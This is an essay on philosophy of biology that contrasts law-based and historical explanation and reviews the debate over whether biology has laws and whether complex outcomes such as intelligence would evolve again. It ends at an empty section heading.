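# Laws and historical accidents: how physics and biology explain, and whether complex outcomes such as intelligence would recur

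## Laws, starting points and histories: the two styles of explanation

Philosophers of science distinguish two ways of explaining why something happened. One derives the event from a general law and the conditions beforehand; the standard examples come from physics. The other traces the particular chain of events that led to it, as historians and many evolutionary biologists do. The difference bears on the old question of whether complex outcomes such as eyes, large animals or intelligence would recur if evolution began again, here or on a similar planet. People who think laws govern these outcomes tend to expect them to recur, unlike people who attribute them to a long series of accidents.

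### An eclipse

A solar eclipse occurs when the Moon passes between the Sun and Earth and casts its shadow on the ground. The Moon comes round to the Sun's side of the sky every month, but its orbit is tilted about five degrees to Earth's, so the shadow usually misses Earth. To predict when it will hit, an astronomer needs the masses, positions and velocities of the three bodies at one moment, and a rule for how they move. Newton's rule is that two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing the force on a body by its mass gives its acceleration, which the astronomer uses to work out its position and velocity a short time later. She then repeats the calculation from the new positions and velocities as many times as needed. Modern calculations add the pull of the other planets and small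 corrections from Einstein's theory. Astronomers had published the track of the total eclipse of 12 August 2026, across Greenland, Iceland and Spain, decades before it happened.

Newton's rule is a law of nature, meaning a true generalisation that names no particular place, time or individual and also holds for cases that have not occurred. The masses, positions and velocities are initial conditions, the state of a system from which the law lets us calculate what happens next. The law does not specify these conditions, so Newton's theory does not imply, for example, that Earth has a moon.

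Many true generalisations are not laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats the philosopher Carl Hempel's example that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if that is true, being on the board does not explain why a member is bald, whereas heating a gas at constant pressure does explain why it expands. Hempel called the problem of distinguishing laws from accidental generalisations "highly recalcitrant", and philosophers still have no agreed solution.

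In *The Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Paul Oppenheim built a general theory on cases like the eclipse. They argued that to explain an event is to deduce a sentence E describing it from a list of conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and a list of laws L₁, …, Lᵣ. The derivation must need the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. Philosophers call this the covering-law model. It implies that anyone who knew the premises early enough could have predicted E, so explanation and prediction differ only in whether the argument comes after the event or before it. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted this and used it to fault everyday explanations. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

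### The spread of mammals

The spread of mammals looks much more like the burst tyre than like the eclipse. Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over a hundred million years, most of them as small animals. Then, 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck Earth. All the dinosaurs except the birds died out, which left the ways of life of large land animals open to the descendants of some surviving mammals, and these became horses, elephants and apes. Luis Alvarez and his collaborators inferred the impact from a layer of iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in rocks of the right age, and not from any general theory of mammals.

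The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the general form of such an account, called narrative explanation, in *Wonderful Life* (1989). An outcome E arose because A, B, C and D came before it, in that order. If any of those stages had gone differently, E would not exist, or would exist in some altered form E′, which a historian could have explained just as well. The laws of nature allowed E but did not require it. Gould held that the evidence for such a story can be as conclusive as any in physics, because many independent records (rocks, fossils, anatomy, the distribution of species) may all support the same sequence of events.

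Hempel replied that anyone who says one event caused another is tacitly claiming that some regularity connects them. Without that claim, the account is only what he called "a mere sequential narrative". He has a point, since the mammal story does rely on regularities, for instance that plants fail without sunlight and that large animals need a great deal of food. But nobody can fill in the gaps in the story well enough to deduce from the asteroid impact that horses would evolve.

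The two accounts disagree most clearly about improbable outcomes. Hempel later allowed explanations that rest on statistical laws, provided that the laws and conditions made the outcome highly probable. Penicillin, for example, explains a recovery if most patients who take it recover. On this view, an unlikely outcome has no explanation. Gould held that the origin of human beings was wildly unlikely but makes perfect sense in retrospect. Gould seems right that unlikely outcomes can be explained. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis, yet doctors rightly explain a case of paresis by the syphilis. Explanations of this sort don't help with forecasting, so a complete and correct account of how intelligence arose on Earth could leave entirely open whether it would arise again.

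### Sciences of laws and sciences of events

The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband drew a similar distinction in 1894. He called the method of the natural sciences nomothetic, or law-giving, and that of the historical disciplines idiographic, or descriptive of the single case. He still argued that history is a science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains. Because he was distinguishing methods, the same subject can be studied in both ways. His example was biology. A naturalist who sorts organisms into types is looking for what is general, while one who reconstructs the descent of Earth's organisms is writing history. Windelband added that a repetition of that history on another planet was neither proven nor even probable.

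Astronomy also uses both styles of explanation. Total eclipses are possible because the Moon, seen from Earth, looks about as large as the Sun. The Moon is drifting away by nearly four centimetres a year, and in some hundreds of millions of years it will look too small to cover the Sun. To explain its present distance, an astronomer has to recount how it formed and how far the tides have pushed it since.

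Biologists usually distinguish between proximate and ultimate causes, following the zoologist Ernst Mayr's 1961 article *Cause and Effect in Biology*. Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had triggered a response in the bird's body, and cold air had come through that night. The bird also left because warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so over many generations selection had favoured birds that migrated. Mayr called day length and weather proximate causes, which act on an individual during its life. He called the history of selection an ultimate cause, though many biologists now prefer "evolutionary".

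A physiologist can study proximate causes much as a physicist would, by repeating a trial on many warblers, whereas evolutionary causes acted once, in one lineage. Selection still follows a regular pattern, operating wherever organisms vary, pass on their variations and leave different numbers of offspring, but what it produces depends on which variations turn up. Philosophers disagree about whether any of biology's generalisations are laws. Tim Lewens (2009), in *Biology, philosophy of*, sets out positions that run from "evolutionary biology writes history" to "philosophers took too narrow an idea of law from physics", and the philosopher John Beatty has argued that evolution itself made such generalisations true and could make them false.

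### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

Gould's book is about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from about 505 million years ago, soon after most of the main animal body plans first appear in the fossil record. In the 1970s and 1980s, palaeontologists at Cambridge redescribed the fossils and found many that seemed to belong to no living group. Gould counted more than twenty designs of arthropod (animals with jointed legs), of which four survived, and perhaps fifteen or more other anatomies with no modern counterpart.

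If those few survived because they were better built, they would win again. Gould suspected that survival was closer to a lottery. To separate the two possibilities, he proposed a thought experiment called "replaying life's tape", in which we erase everything that happened after the Burgess seas, let life run again, and see whether the result resembles the original. Among the Burgess animals was *Pikaia*, a two-inch swimmer close to the ancestry of the vertebrates. Had it died out, Gould argued, there might be no fish, birds or people. If ten designs out of a hundred survive by luck, he noted, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors, and he doubted that a million replays would again produce "anything like *Homo sapiens*". The biologist Jacques Monod had held a related view, describing the biosphere as "compatible with first principles but not deducible from these principles"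 in a passage quoted in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024).

The figure of 17 trillion counts possible sets of survivors. It leaves open whether all the sets were equally likely and whether different survivors would have made a different sort of world, since ten other designs might have ended up in much the same roles. The fossil evidence for Gould's argument has also weakened. *Hallucigenia*, one of the strangest of the Burgess animals, turned out to have been drawn upside down, and palaeontologists now place it near the living velvet worms. Most of the Burgess animals belong near familiar groups, so there were fewer distinct designs to choose among than Gould described.

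Simon Conway Morris, one of the Cambridge palaeontologists whose work Gould was celebrating, came to the opposite conclusion. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, recall that he compared evolution to a drop of water, which gravity pulls along a predictable path of least resistance until it inevitably reaches the ocean. In his view, there are a finite number of habitable niches and a finite number of workable ways to live in them. His main evidence is convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. How strongly this evidence supports his view depends on how one counts the cases.

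Conway Morris, in *Evolution* (2010), added that complex organs tend to draw on parts that already existed. Sponges have no nerves, yet they have many of the proteins that other animals use on the receiving side of a nerve junction. Acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use for signalling, occurs in plants, and the growing tips of bamboo can contain eighty times the concentration found in a rat's brain. Bacteria evolved their own version of the sodium channels that carry nerve impulses. A nervous system is therefore less improbable than it looks, and in his view "something very like a human" is inevitable, but only on a suitable planet. This condition explains the subtitle of his *Life's solution* (2003), "inevitable humans in a lonely universe".

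An evolutionary step is easier when the parts for it already exist, but their existence does not show that the step will happen. Plants have had acetylcholine for hundreds of millions of years without evolving brains. Conway Morris also grants that, on present evidence, animal muscles and nervous systems each arose once, as did the mitochondria that power complex cells. He suspects, though, that later convergence may have hidden other origins.

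### Two meanings of "contingency"

Gould called what he had found contingency, meaning that an outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Beatty showed in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould's use of the term conflates two claims.

One is unpredictability, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different ends. In a computer simulation that Beatty reproduces, a population of 100 evolves without selection, and two runs with the same initial gene frequency reach different outcomes through random sampling alone. Even with selection, two identical populations in identical environments may diverge because useful mutations arise in a different order.

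The other claim is causal dependence, which means that different starting points lead to different ends. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position carries no trace of where it began. Whales and fish lack legs for the same reason, but whales, unlike the marble, still carry a trace of their history in the remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors. If both claims hold, earlier states are necessary but not sufficient for the outcome.

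Outcomes depend on the past in both physics and biology. The date of an eclipse depends on its past as thoroughly as anything in evolution does. If the Moon had been somewhere else in the year 1000, every later eclipse would have come at a different time. The difference is that eclipses are easier to predict, because astronomers can measure the starting state and small errors in it stay small for centuries.

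Beatty's later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, discusses two versions of Gould's thought experiment. In some passages Gould restarts life "from an identical starting point", and in others he slightly alters some early event. If the world is deterministic, a replay from an identical state must reproduce history exactly, so only the altered version can test whether history would recur. If some events are matters of real chance, the identical version is enough. Beatty thinks that Gould meant the identical version and believed in real chance. The distinction matters less for forecasting, because any starting point a biologist could describe, such as "these species, in these numbers, in this sea", covers an enormous range of exact states, and replays from it could differ even in a deterministic world.

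### What would have to happen again

"Would it happen again?" has no answer until someone says what "it" is. This is the level of description, meaning how finely one specifies the outcome. Every camera eye is an eye, and every camera eye built by exactly the human genes is a camera eye, so for any given replay

P(eye) ≥ P(camera eye) ≥ P(camera eye built by these genes).

Moving down the list can only lower the probability, and the drop may be very large. Gould accepted this. He thought the origin of life was "virtually inevitable" given the chemistry of the early Earth. He also expected mobile animals to have matching left and right sides, and large organisms to differ in shape from small ones, because volume grows faster than surface area. He thought physical law sets broad limits on what can evolve, and contingency settles nearly everything of interest within them.

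The starting point matters as much. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (2015) makes the point that predictions depend on whether one rewinds the tape a short way or a long way. The chance of an outcome O from an early state A is an average over the later states s that A might lead to:

P(O | A) = Σ P(s | A) × P(O | s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Pikaia*'s line had a one in ten chance of surviving, and that large-brained animals evolve eight times in ten if it survives and never if it does not. The chance of large-brained animals is then 8 per cent starting from the Burgess seas and 80 per cent starting just after *Pikaia*'s line survived. Large brains can therefore be correctly called a fluke from the first starting point and likely from the second. Conway Morris would dispute the "never", because he thinks some other lineage would have evolved large brains.

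The environment must be held fixed as well. Tobler and colleagues compared gene activity in the gills of ten fish populations that had separately colonised springs full of toxic hydrogen sulfide. Closely related fishes had not evolved more similar changes than distantly related ones, but populations from springs with similar water chemistry and climate had. A biologist who overlooked the differences between the springs could have attributed the differences in gene activity to chance. Tobler and colleagues warn that a failure to converge is not by itself evidence of contingency.

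With these things fixed, part of the quarrel between Gould and Conway Morris disappears. Conway Morris need not disagree with Gould about whether a replay would bring back mammals, or any other particular branch of the tree, because his claim is about kinds of organism, not lineages. They do contradict each other on whether it would produce "anything like *Homo sapiens*". Gould's position on self-conscious intelligence of any form is unclear. He imagines a replay that ends without it, but two pages later writes that he does not know whether it arose by law or by accident, only that Earth "has never come close a second time". Whether that is true depends on how similar to a human mind another mind must be to count as close.

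## Philosophical arguments over whether biology has laws

If biology had its own laws, a forecaster could try to predict whether intelligence would evolve again roughly as astronomers predict eclipses, by applying the laws to a starting state. John Beatty made the best-known argument that biology has no such laws, and philosophers have disputed it since the 1980s. They began by asking whether biology has laws, but several now think it more useful to ask how far one can rely on a given regularity.

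### Beatty's argument

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, reasons roughly as follows.

1. Every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from these plus initial conditions), or is distinctively biological.
2. A distinctively biological generalisation, where it holds, holds because evolution made certain traits common.
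3. Evolution could have made other traits common instead, and may still do so.
4. A law of nature describes what nature requires, and not merely what happens to be true.
5. So no distinctively biological generalisation is a law.

In the first step, Beatty accepts that organisms obey the laws of physics, so evolution will never produce a cat whose fall breaks Newton's laws. He denies only that biology has further laws of its own.

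The fourth step relies on the same contrast as Hempel's bald school board, which Beatty illustrates with two metals. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is a hundred metres across, and presumably no solid sphere of gold is either. Physics rules out the uranium sphere, since a ball of uranium-235 about 17 centimetres across can sustain a chain reaction. A gold sphere that size would weigh about ten million tonnes, far more than people have ever mined, but nothing rules it out, and nobody happens to have made one. Beatty thinks that biology's generalisations resemble the one about gold.

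His main example is Mendel's first law of inheritance. A sexual organism has two copies of each gene, and according to the law half of its gametes (sperm or eggs) carry one copy and half carry the other. But genes influence how an organism makes gametes, and some genes bias the process so that they end up in more than half of the gametes. Fair segregation, the 50:50 split, is therefore a trait like any other, and its prevalence needs an evolutionary explanation, which has been hard to find. The biologist Graham Bell reported in 1982 that many of his colleagues found it easier to imagine conditions that would favour biased segregation than fair segregation.

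Much of evolutionary theory rests on this law. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q = 1 − p. With random mating, a fraction p² of the population is AA, 2pq is Aa and q² is aa. AA parents pass on only A, and Aa parents pass on A in half of their gametes, so the frequency of A in the next generation is

p² + ½(2pq) = p(p + q) = p.

Under the Hardy–Weinberg law, which population geneticists use as their baseline, allele frequencies stay constant unless selection, mutation, migration or chance changes them. This assumes that Aa parents pass on A in half their gametes. If they pass it on in a fraction k instead, the frequency of A changes by pq(2k − 1) in each generation, where p and q are the frequencies of A and a. With p = 0.1 and k = 0.9, A rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent in one generation, even though it gives its carriers no advantage. Beatty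 concludes that the principles of evolutionary genetics are themselves outcomes of evolution.

The Krebs cycle is a loop of eight chemical reactions by which most oxygen-using organisms get energy from food. This regularity can belong to either of his two groups, depending on how a biologist words it. It is a fact of chemistry that these substances react in this way, given these enzymes and temperatures. But the statement that oxygen-using organisms process their food this way is about which enzymes they can make, and so about their history. Hans Krebs, who worked out the cycle, spent his later years trying to explain why it is so common, and argued that other ways of breaking down acetic acid, its starting material, yield less energy. The generalisation about oxygen-using organisms also has exceptions, since some take a short cut that skips two of the eight steps.

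### Changing conditions and different solutions

Beatty distinguishes two senses in which biological generalisations are contingent. In the weaker sense, the conditions that made a trait common may change, and the trait may then become rare. His light-hearted example is that humans are relatively hairless. Biologists have variously proposed that we lost our body hair because it harboured disease-carrying insects, trapped heat once our ancestors walked upright, or put off mates. Whichever is right, the circumstances that favoured hairlessness could have been different and may not last.

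In the stronger sense, evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point under the same selection pressures. One reason is that mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, so different populations get different mutations. The other is functional equivalence, which means that there are several ways to meet the same need. Beatty takes an example from Darwin, who thought that orchids had evolved from one ancestral species, with much the same insects available to pollinate them. Some orchids had turned one part of the flower into a lure or trap and some had used another part, and even those that used the same part often used it differently, so only cross-fertilisation was predictable.

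Bergmann's rule, that populations of a warm-blooded species tend to have larger bodies in colder places, faces the same difficulty. The usual explanation is that larger animals have less surface per unit of volume through which to lose heat. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape has four times the surface but eight times the volume. The geometry holds everywhere, but the rule has many exceptions, because an animal can also keep warm by growing thicker fur or by burrowing. A biologist who knew only that the climate was about to turn colder could expect animals to get better at conserving heat, but could be much less sure that their bodies would become larger.

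This stronger sense is the unpredictability that Beatty later separated from causal dependence, and it supports his thesis better. Many biologists describe mutation as random and selection as the orderly part of evolution. If they were right, outcomes would be predictable wherever selection was strong. Beatty's orchid example suggests that strong selection may determine which need a species meets but not how the species meets it.

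### Rescuing laws by adding conditions

Narrowing a generalisation can often save it from its exceptions. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that an organism with biased segregation does not make Mendel's law false if the law applies only to organisms of a certain type. Beatty accepts the logic but asks what the type is. If it is "sexual organisms", as biologists usually state the law, then organisms with biased segregation still make it false. If it is "organisms in which nothing disturbs 50:50 segregation", then the law is true only by definition.

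A more promising version of the law would be that sexual organisms segregate their genes fairly where selection favours fair segregation. Beatty replies that functional equivalence threatens this version too, because nobody can yet rule out another solution to the same problem, just as fur is an alternative to large body size for keeping warm.

Another approach is to include the genes in the law's conditions, so that any organism with these genes, in these environments, segregates fairly. Beatty thinks there may be laws of this kind, but they would be very hard to state, because a gene's effect depends on which other genes are present, and those can evolve too. To rule out exceptions, the statement would have to trace the chemistry from the DNA to the trait, and he argues that it would then be a law of chemistry. By the same reasoning, candidate laws that rest on geometry or physics, such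 as the rule for the number of proteins in a virus's shell or the scaling of metabolic rate with body mass, would not be distinctively biological either, if they hold without exception.

A weakness of this reply is that it depends on where one draws the boundary between sciences. A forecaster could use an exceptionless law about genes whether or not it counted as biology. The more serious limitation is that a law about what certain genes do can't be used to predict whether those genes will evolve.

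### Sober's reply

Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, accepts Beatty's account of where Mendel's law came from but denies that lawlessness follows. Let I stand for the conditions that led to fair segregation, such as the variants present in ancestral populations and how well each survived and reproduced. Beatty has shown that the regularity depends on I. But his account also points to a second generalisation:

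(L) If I obtains at one time, then the regularity will hold afterwards.

The regularity depends on I, but that does not make L depend on anything. Moreover, Beatty claims that evolution caused the regularity, and when one event causes another, scientists normally expect some general connection between events of those kinds to lie behind it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe denied that the word "cause" implies any such law. Sober replies that she may be right about the word, but the expectation is still part of scientific practice.

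Beatty's stronger sense of contingency seems to refute L, because the same conditions can lead to different outcomes. Sober answers that L can be a statement about probabilities. J. B. S. Haldane published a result of this kind in 1927. If a new mutation raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through a large population is only about 2s, because accidents usually eliminate it while it still has few carriers. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore fails about 98 times in 100. If it arises independently 35 times, the chance that at least one copy spreads is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 50 per cent. Two replays from the same state may well differ, but the odds are the same for any population that meets the assumptions, whatever its history.

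Haldane's result is mathematical, as are many general statements in evolutionary theory. Sober's own example is the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate at which a population's fitness increases with its additive genetic variance in fitness (roughly, the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit). Sober calls such statements process laws because they describe how systems of a given type change over time, whenever they start. Beatty doesn't count them as laws, since he requires a law to be an empirical claim that observation could refute. Sober points out that he and Beatty therefore agree that evolution has no empirical laws. He adds that, by Beatty's definition, biologists stop doing biology whenever they build a mathematical model, which seems odd.

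In *Pragmatic Laws* (1997), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell finds no logical error in Sober's argument, but she thinks the letter I hides important differences between the conditions it stands for. She compares Mendel's law with Fourier's law, which describes how heat flows through a material. Fourier's law also depends on a condition, namely that the universe has not reached a uniform temperature. That condition has held since the first minutes after the Big Bang and is extremely unlikely to change soon, so physicists hardly need to mention it. In Mendel's case, I requires that fair segregation had an advantage over its rivals, that no other pressures cancelled that advantage, and that mutation, migration and chance did not override it. These conditions are numerous and unstable, and small differences in them may have large effects.

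Mitchell's point seems decisive for forecasting. The existence of L shows that a trait's evolution can follow a law. But a forecaster who knows L still has to find out whether I will hold, and Beatty's argument was about how easily I could have failed to hold.

### Disputes about how much a cause matters

Beatty also points out that biologists often agree that a mechanism exists but disagree about how many cases it covers. Evolutionary biologists, for example, have several theories of how new species form and dispute how often each applies. Isaac Newton advised natural philosophers to assign the same effects to the same causes as far as possible. Beatty thinks biologists instead tolerate several theories because evolution gives them no reason to expect a single theory to cover every case.

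Sober replies with an example from the philosopher Martin Carrier. A body near Earth's surface falls with constant acceleration if gravity is the only force acting on it. Parachutists do not fall with constant acceleration, but this does not refute the law, because air resistance also acts on them. Physicists too have to work out how much each force matters in a given case. Newton's advice included the words "as far as possible", so a good Newtonian will accept several causes when the evidence requires it.

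One of Beatty's own examples supports Sober. Biologists have long argued about whether selection or chance explains most changes in DNA and proteins. Much of the answer depends on Ns, the product of the effective population size N and the advantage s that a gene confers. When Ns is far below 1, chance determines the gene's fate. An advantage of one in ten thousand is negligible in a population of 100, where Ns is 0.01, but matters greatly in a population of a million, where Ns is 100. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about the usual values of N and s.

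The parachutist comparison does not fit all of Beatty's examples, however. Mitchell distinguishes cases where several causes act together on one outcome, as gravity and air resistance do, from cases where different organisms use different mechanisms. Biologists once hoped that a mechanism for switching genes on and off in gut bacteria would hold for all organisms, including elephants. They then found several other mechanisms, and no single mechanism or combination turned out to be universal. Physicists can calculate how any body falls by combining the effects of gravity and air resistance, but biologists cannot work out how elephants regulate their genes from knowing how bacteria do.

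### Many structures, one function

Alexander Rosenberg, another philosopher of biology, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a 1994 book that Sober also discusses. Natural selection favours whatever performs a function, regardless of the structure that performs it. Prey animals escape their predators in so many physically different ways that "able to evade predators" picks out no physical property they share. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Rosenberg thought that it had made the living world too complicated for people ever to discover any biological law except the principle of natural selection. He regarded the rest of biology as a set of useful instruments.

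Sober answers that multiple realisation does not prevent people from finding general truths. Fitness is the clearest case, since a fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium have almost nothing physical in common. Yet biologists have many general results about the causes and consequences of differences in fitness, such as Fisher's theorem, and did not need to list every physical basis of fitness to find them.

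He also sketches an argument that multiple realisation is compatible with laws. Suppose a biological property P can take the physical forms A₁, A₂ and so on, and another property Q can take the forms B₁, B₂ and so on. If A₁ always produces B₁, A₂ always produces B₂, and likewise for every other pair, then P always produces Q.

This sketch works only if every way of having P leads to some way of having Q. That is true of fitness, more or less by definition, because a fitter organism is one that tends to leave more offspring. It is much less obviously true of other properties. Armour and speed are both ways to evade predators, for example, but a heavily armoured animal and a fast one may go on to evolve very differently. Sober is right that Rosenberg gave no reason to think biological laws are undiscoverable in principle, but biologists have to check case by case whether a particular regularity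 holds across all the physical forms of a trait.

### Causal regularities and distributions

Waters (1998), in *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*, argues that the whole debate confused two kinds of generalisation. A distribution describes where things of some kind occur, or how common they are. A causal regularity describes how things of a certain make-up behave. One textbook sentence often expresses both. For example, Waters quotes a description of the major arteries as having a thick layer of elastic tissue that allows them to expand when blood enters them. The presence of this layer in arteries is a distribution, which evolution could change. The tendency of vessels with such a layer to stretch under pressure is a causal regularity, which would still hold if evolution did away with elastic arteries. It would also apply to veins if they had enough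 of the protein elastin, which they do not, and it held for the arteries of the Apollo astronauts in space.

Mendel's law divides in the same way. Cell biology explains why organisms with certain cellular machinery segregate their genes equally. Natural selection may explain why most sexual organisms have that machinery. Beatty showed that the prevalence of the machinery is contingent, but Waters argues that this implies nothing about how the machinery behaves.

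Critics could object that Waters's regularities are hard to state precisely. Elastic blood vessels sometimes fail to stretch because of ageing, injury or a genetic defect, so the claim that they stretch is strictly false. Waters grants that biologists rarely describe the relevant kind completely, and that they could protect any claim by declaring every counterexample to be of a different kind. He thinks this strategy defeats itself, because each exclusion leaves the regularity covering fewer cases and explaining less.

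Beatty could still say that what remains is chemistry, but then the disagreement would be mostly about labels, because he and Waters both hold that distributions are contingent. Whether intelligence would evolve again is a question about distributions, so Waters's defence of regularities does not by itself make the answer more predictable, though it does show where predictions could come from. One of his causal regularities is that birds tend to eat moths whose colour differs from the surfaces where the moths usually rest. A biologist who knows the colour of the trees in a wood and the varieties of moth there can often forecast which variety will become common. Such forecasts become harder over millions of years, because the varieties, the birds and the trees all change.

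### How far a regularity extends

The question then becomes how widely a regularity holds. *Does Biology Have Laws?* (Brandon 1997) starts from a puzzle raised by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. After a chemist carefully tests a new substance once, we are confident that all samples will share its properties, but after seeing any number of black crows, we would still believe a reliable witness who reported a grey one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called generalisations like the chemist's projectible, meaning that a few instances justify extending them to new cases.

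Robert Brandon argues that biology's regularities can explain, and can support claims about what would have happened, without being projectible to unlimited new cases. Suppose botanists study a field for three years and find that its patchy, changeable conditions favour plants that reproduce sexually. If those conditions have lasted for a hundred generations, they help explain why most of the seeds there come from sexual reproduction. The finding also implies that a plant making all its seeds asexually would have done badly in that field. But the botanists can infer hardly anything from it about the next field.

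He finds the same contrast in how scientists spend their time. Physicists expect Planck's constant to be the same everywhere, so one accurate measurement is enough. Evolutionary biologists have to measure the strength of selection and the rates of mutation and migration again for each population and place. They also need field experiments, because it is easy to create laboratory conditions that rarely or never occur in nature.

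The number of cases that fit a regularity can be a poor guide to how far it extends. Almost all life on Earth uses the same genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate DNA into proteins, though small variations exist, for example in mitochondria. Francis Crick called the code a "frozen accident" because any change to it would have altered many proteins at once, almost certainly for the worse. Brandon remarks that we would be foolhardy to expect the same code in life on Mars, unless it shared an origin with ours. Billions of organisms have the code, but they inherited it from a common ancestor, so they give little more evidence than that one ancestor would about which code would arise if life began independently.

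James Woodward, who works on causation, tests a relation by asking whether it would still hold if someone intervened to change one of the things it relates. A spring's pull remains proportional to how far one stretches it, unless one overstretches it. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. Woodward calls the spring's relation invariant, and thinks a relation can explain things within the range where it is invariant even if it fails outside that range. Changing an animal's size would change how fast it lost heat, so the geometry behind Bergmann's rule passes the test. The rule itself is less secure, since a population moved to a colder place might respond with thicker fur.

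Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, argues that every scientific law depends on conditions that could have been otherwise. Galileo's law of falling bodies gives an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared only because of Earth's mass and size. On the Moon the figure is about 1.6. She therefore places generalisations on a scale according to how stable their conditions are. The conservation of mass and energy is near the most stable end, followed by the limit on uranium spheres, Galileo's law, the absence of giant gold spheres and Mendel's laws. At the other end is Goodman's example that all the coins in his pocket are copper, which would become false as soon as he put a quarter in. She even applies the idea of a replay to the gold spheres, suggesting that if the history of the universe had run differently, more gold might have gathered in one place.

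Mitchell distinguishes stability from strength, which is how firmly the outcome follows when the conditions hold. The second law of thermodynamics, which concerns the increase of disorder, is extremely stable, but it makes a decrease in disorder overwhelmingly improbable rather than impossible. Generalisations also differ in how much detail they leave out. Darwin could apply natural selection to both cowslips and pigeons because the theory leaves out nearly everything about them. For the same reason, a biologist needs a lot of local information to derive any particular forecast from the theory.

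Mitchell has no common unit for measuring stability, so her scale gives only a rough order. In practice, the less stable the conditions are, the more one has to know about a new case before applying the generalisation.

Philosophers still differ on what to call a law. Mitchell would extend the word to generalisations that support reliable expectations within limits. Brandon would keep the stricter definition, because a looser one would blur the contrast between physics and biology that he wants to explain. In *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them* (2023), Creath argues that biology has statistical laws, notably in evolutionary theory, and that this is compatible with the basic commitments of those who, like Beatty, regard biology as historical. If so, much of the earlier disagreement was about the meaning of "law".

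### Measuring contingency

Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, proposes a way to measure degrees of contingency. He first requires each claim to specify its modal range, the set of evolutionary scenarios over which it is supposed to hold. For example, the claim that eyes would evolve again might refer to all the lineages on Earth or to all Earth-like planets, and the answer could differ between the two.

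He then says that someone who expects traits to recur has to believe that a given environment reliably produces a given trait, and that the environment itself occurs more than once. Convergence supports this view, whereas a form that evolved only once counts against it. The platypus, with its electrically sensitive bill and venomous spur, is a favourite example. Wong gives four possible reasons why a form might evolve only once. The environment may have been unique, selection may have been too weak or too dependent on the mutations available, there may have been other solutions to the same problem, or some improbable event may have intervened.

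The measurement itself is simple. Suppose that in some range each form has a probability θ of evolving only once. If a biologist examines n forms and finds k one-offs, the likelihood of θ (the probability that it gives to these findings, in the order observed) is

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The likelihood is greatest when θ equals k/n. If three forms out of ten evolved only once, the best estimate is 0.3. The evidence would be weak, though, since it favours 0.3 over 0.5 by a factor of only about 2.3. It would still rule out both extremes, because there would be no one-offs if θ were 0 and no convergence if θ were 1.

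The formula is sound, but it is hard to choose what to count. A biologist who counts wings will find several independent origins, but may find only one for pointed, stiff-feathered wings like the peregrine falcon's. Wong argues that the purpose of the inquiry should determine how finely to describe a trait, and that biologists should compare one-offs and convergences only at the same level of description. Even so, nobody has a neutral list of traits to sample from, and unusual traits attract attention.

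A trait may have evolved only once because the first species to have it took over the available way of life and shut out later arrivals. Wong classes this as a case of a unique environment, and hence as evidence for contingency. That can mislead forecasts of a replay, because the way of life would be vacant again and another lineage might well take it up.

### What a forecaster can use

Whether or not a regularity is called a law, a forecaster must estimate how likely its conditions are to hold and how reliably the outcome follows if they do. Sober's L concerns only the second estimate. Beatty's weaker sense of contingency gives a reason to doubt that the conditions will hold, and his stronger sense gives a reason to think that the outcome may be far from certain even when they do. An outcome that several different sets of conditions can produce may be likely even if each set is rare.

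How likely the conditions are depends mainly on where the replay starts, as it did with *Pikaia*. Fair segregation and the genetic code both evolved long before the animals of the Burgess Shale, which inherited them. Someone who imagines rewinding life to the Burgess seas can treat both almost as laws of nature, because their conditions are already in place, but for a replay from the origin of life they have to ask how likely such a code or system of inheritance was to evolve.

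A regularity about intelligence would need the same scrutiny. Suppose biologists found that long-lived animals in changeable surroundings usually evolve larger brains. If all the cases were mammals, the regularity might depend on something mammals inherited from a common ancestor, and it would be unsafe to extend it to a replay in which mammals never appeared. Cases in distantly related groups would make it much safer. The forecaster would also need to know how often animals in such surroundings manage without larger brains, for example by breeding quickly or moving away, as some animals cope with cold with fur or burrows instead of larger bodies.

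## What physical theory can and cannot predict, in physics and in living things

Philosophers who contrast biology with physics usually have in mind the physics of predictable events such as eclipses. But physicists also study systems whose future they cannot calculate, and they have learned much about which features of these systems they can still predict. Some hope the same methods will lead to general laws of life.

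### Facts that no law will yield

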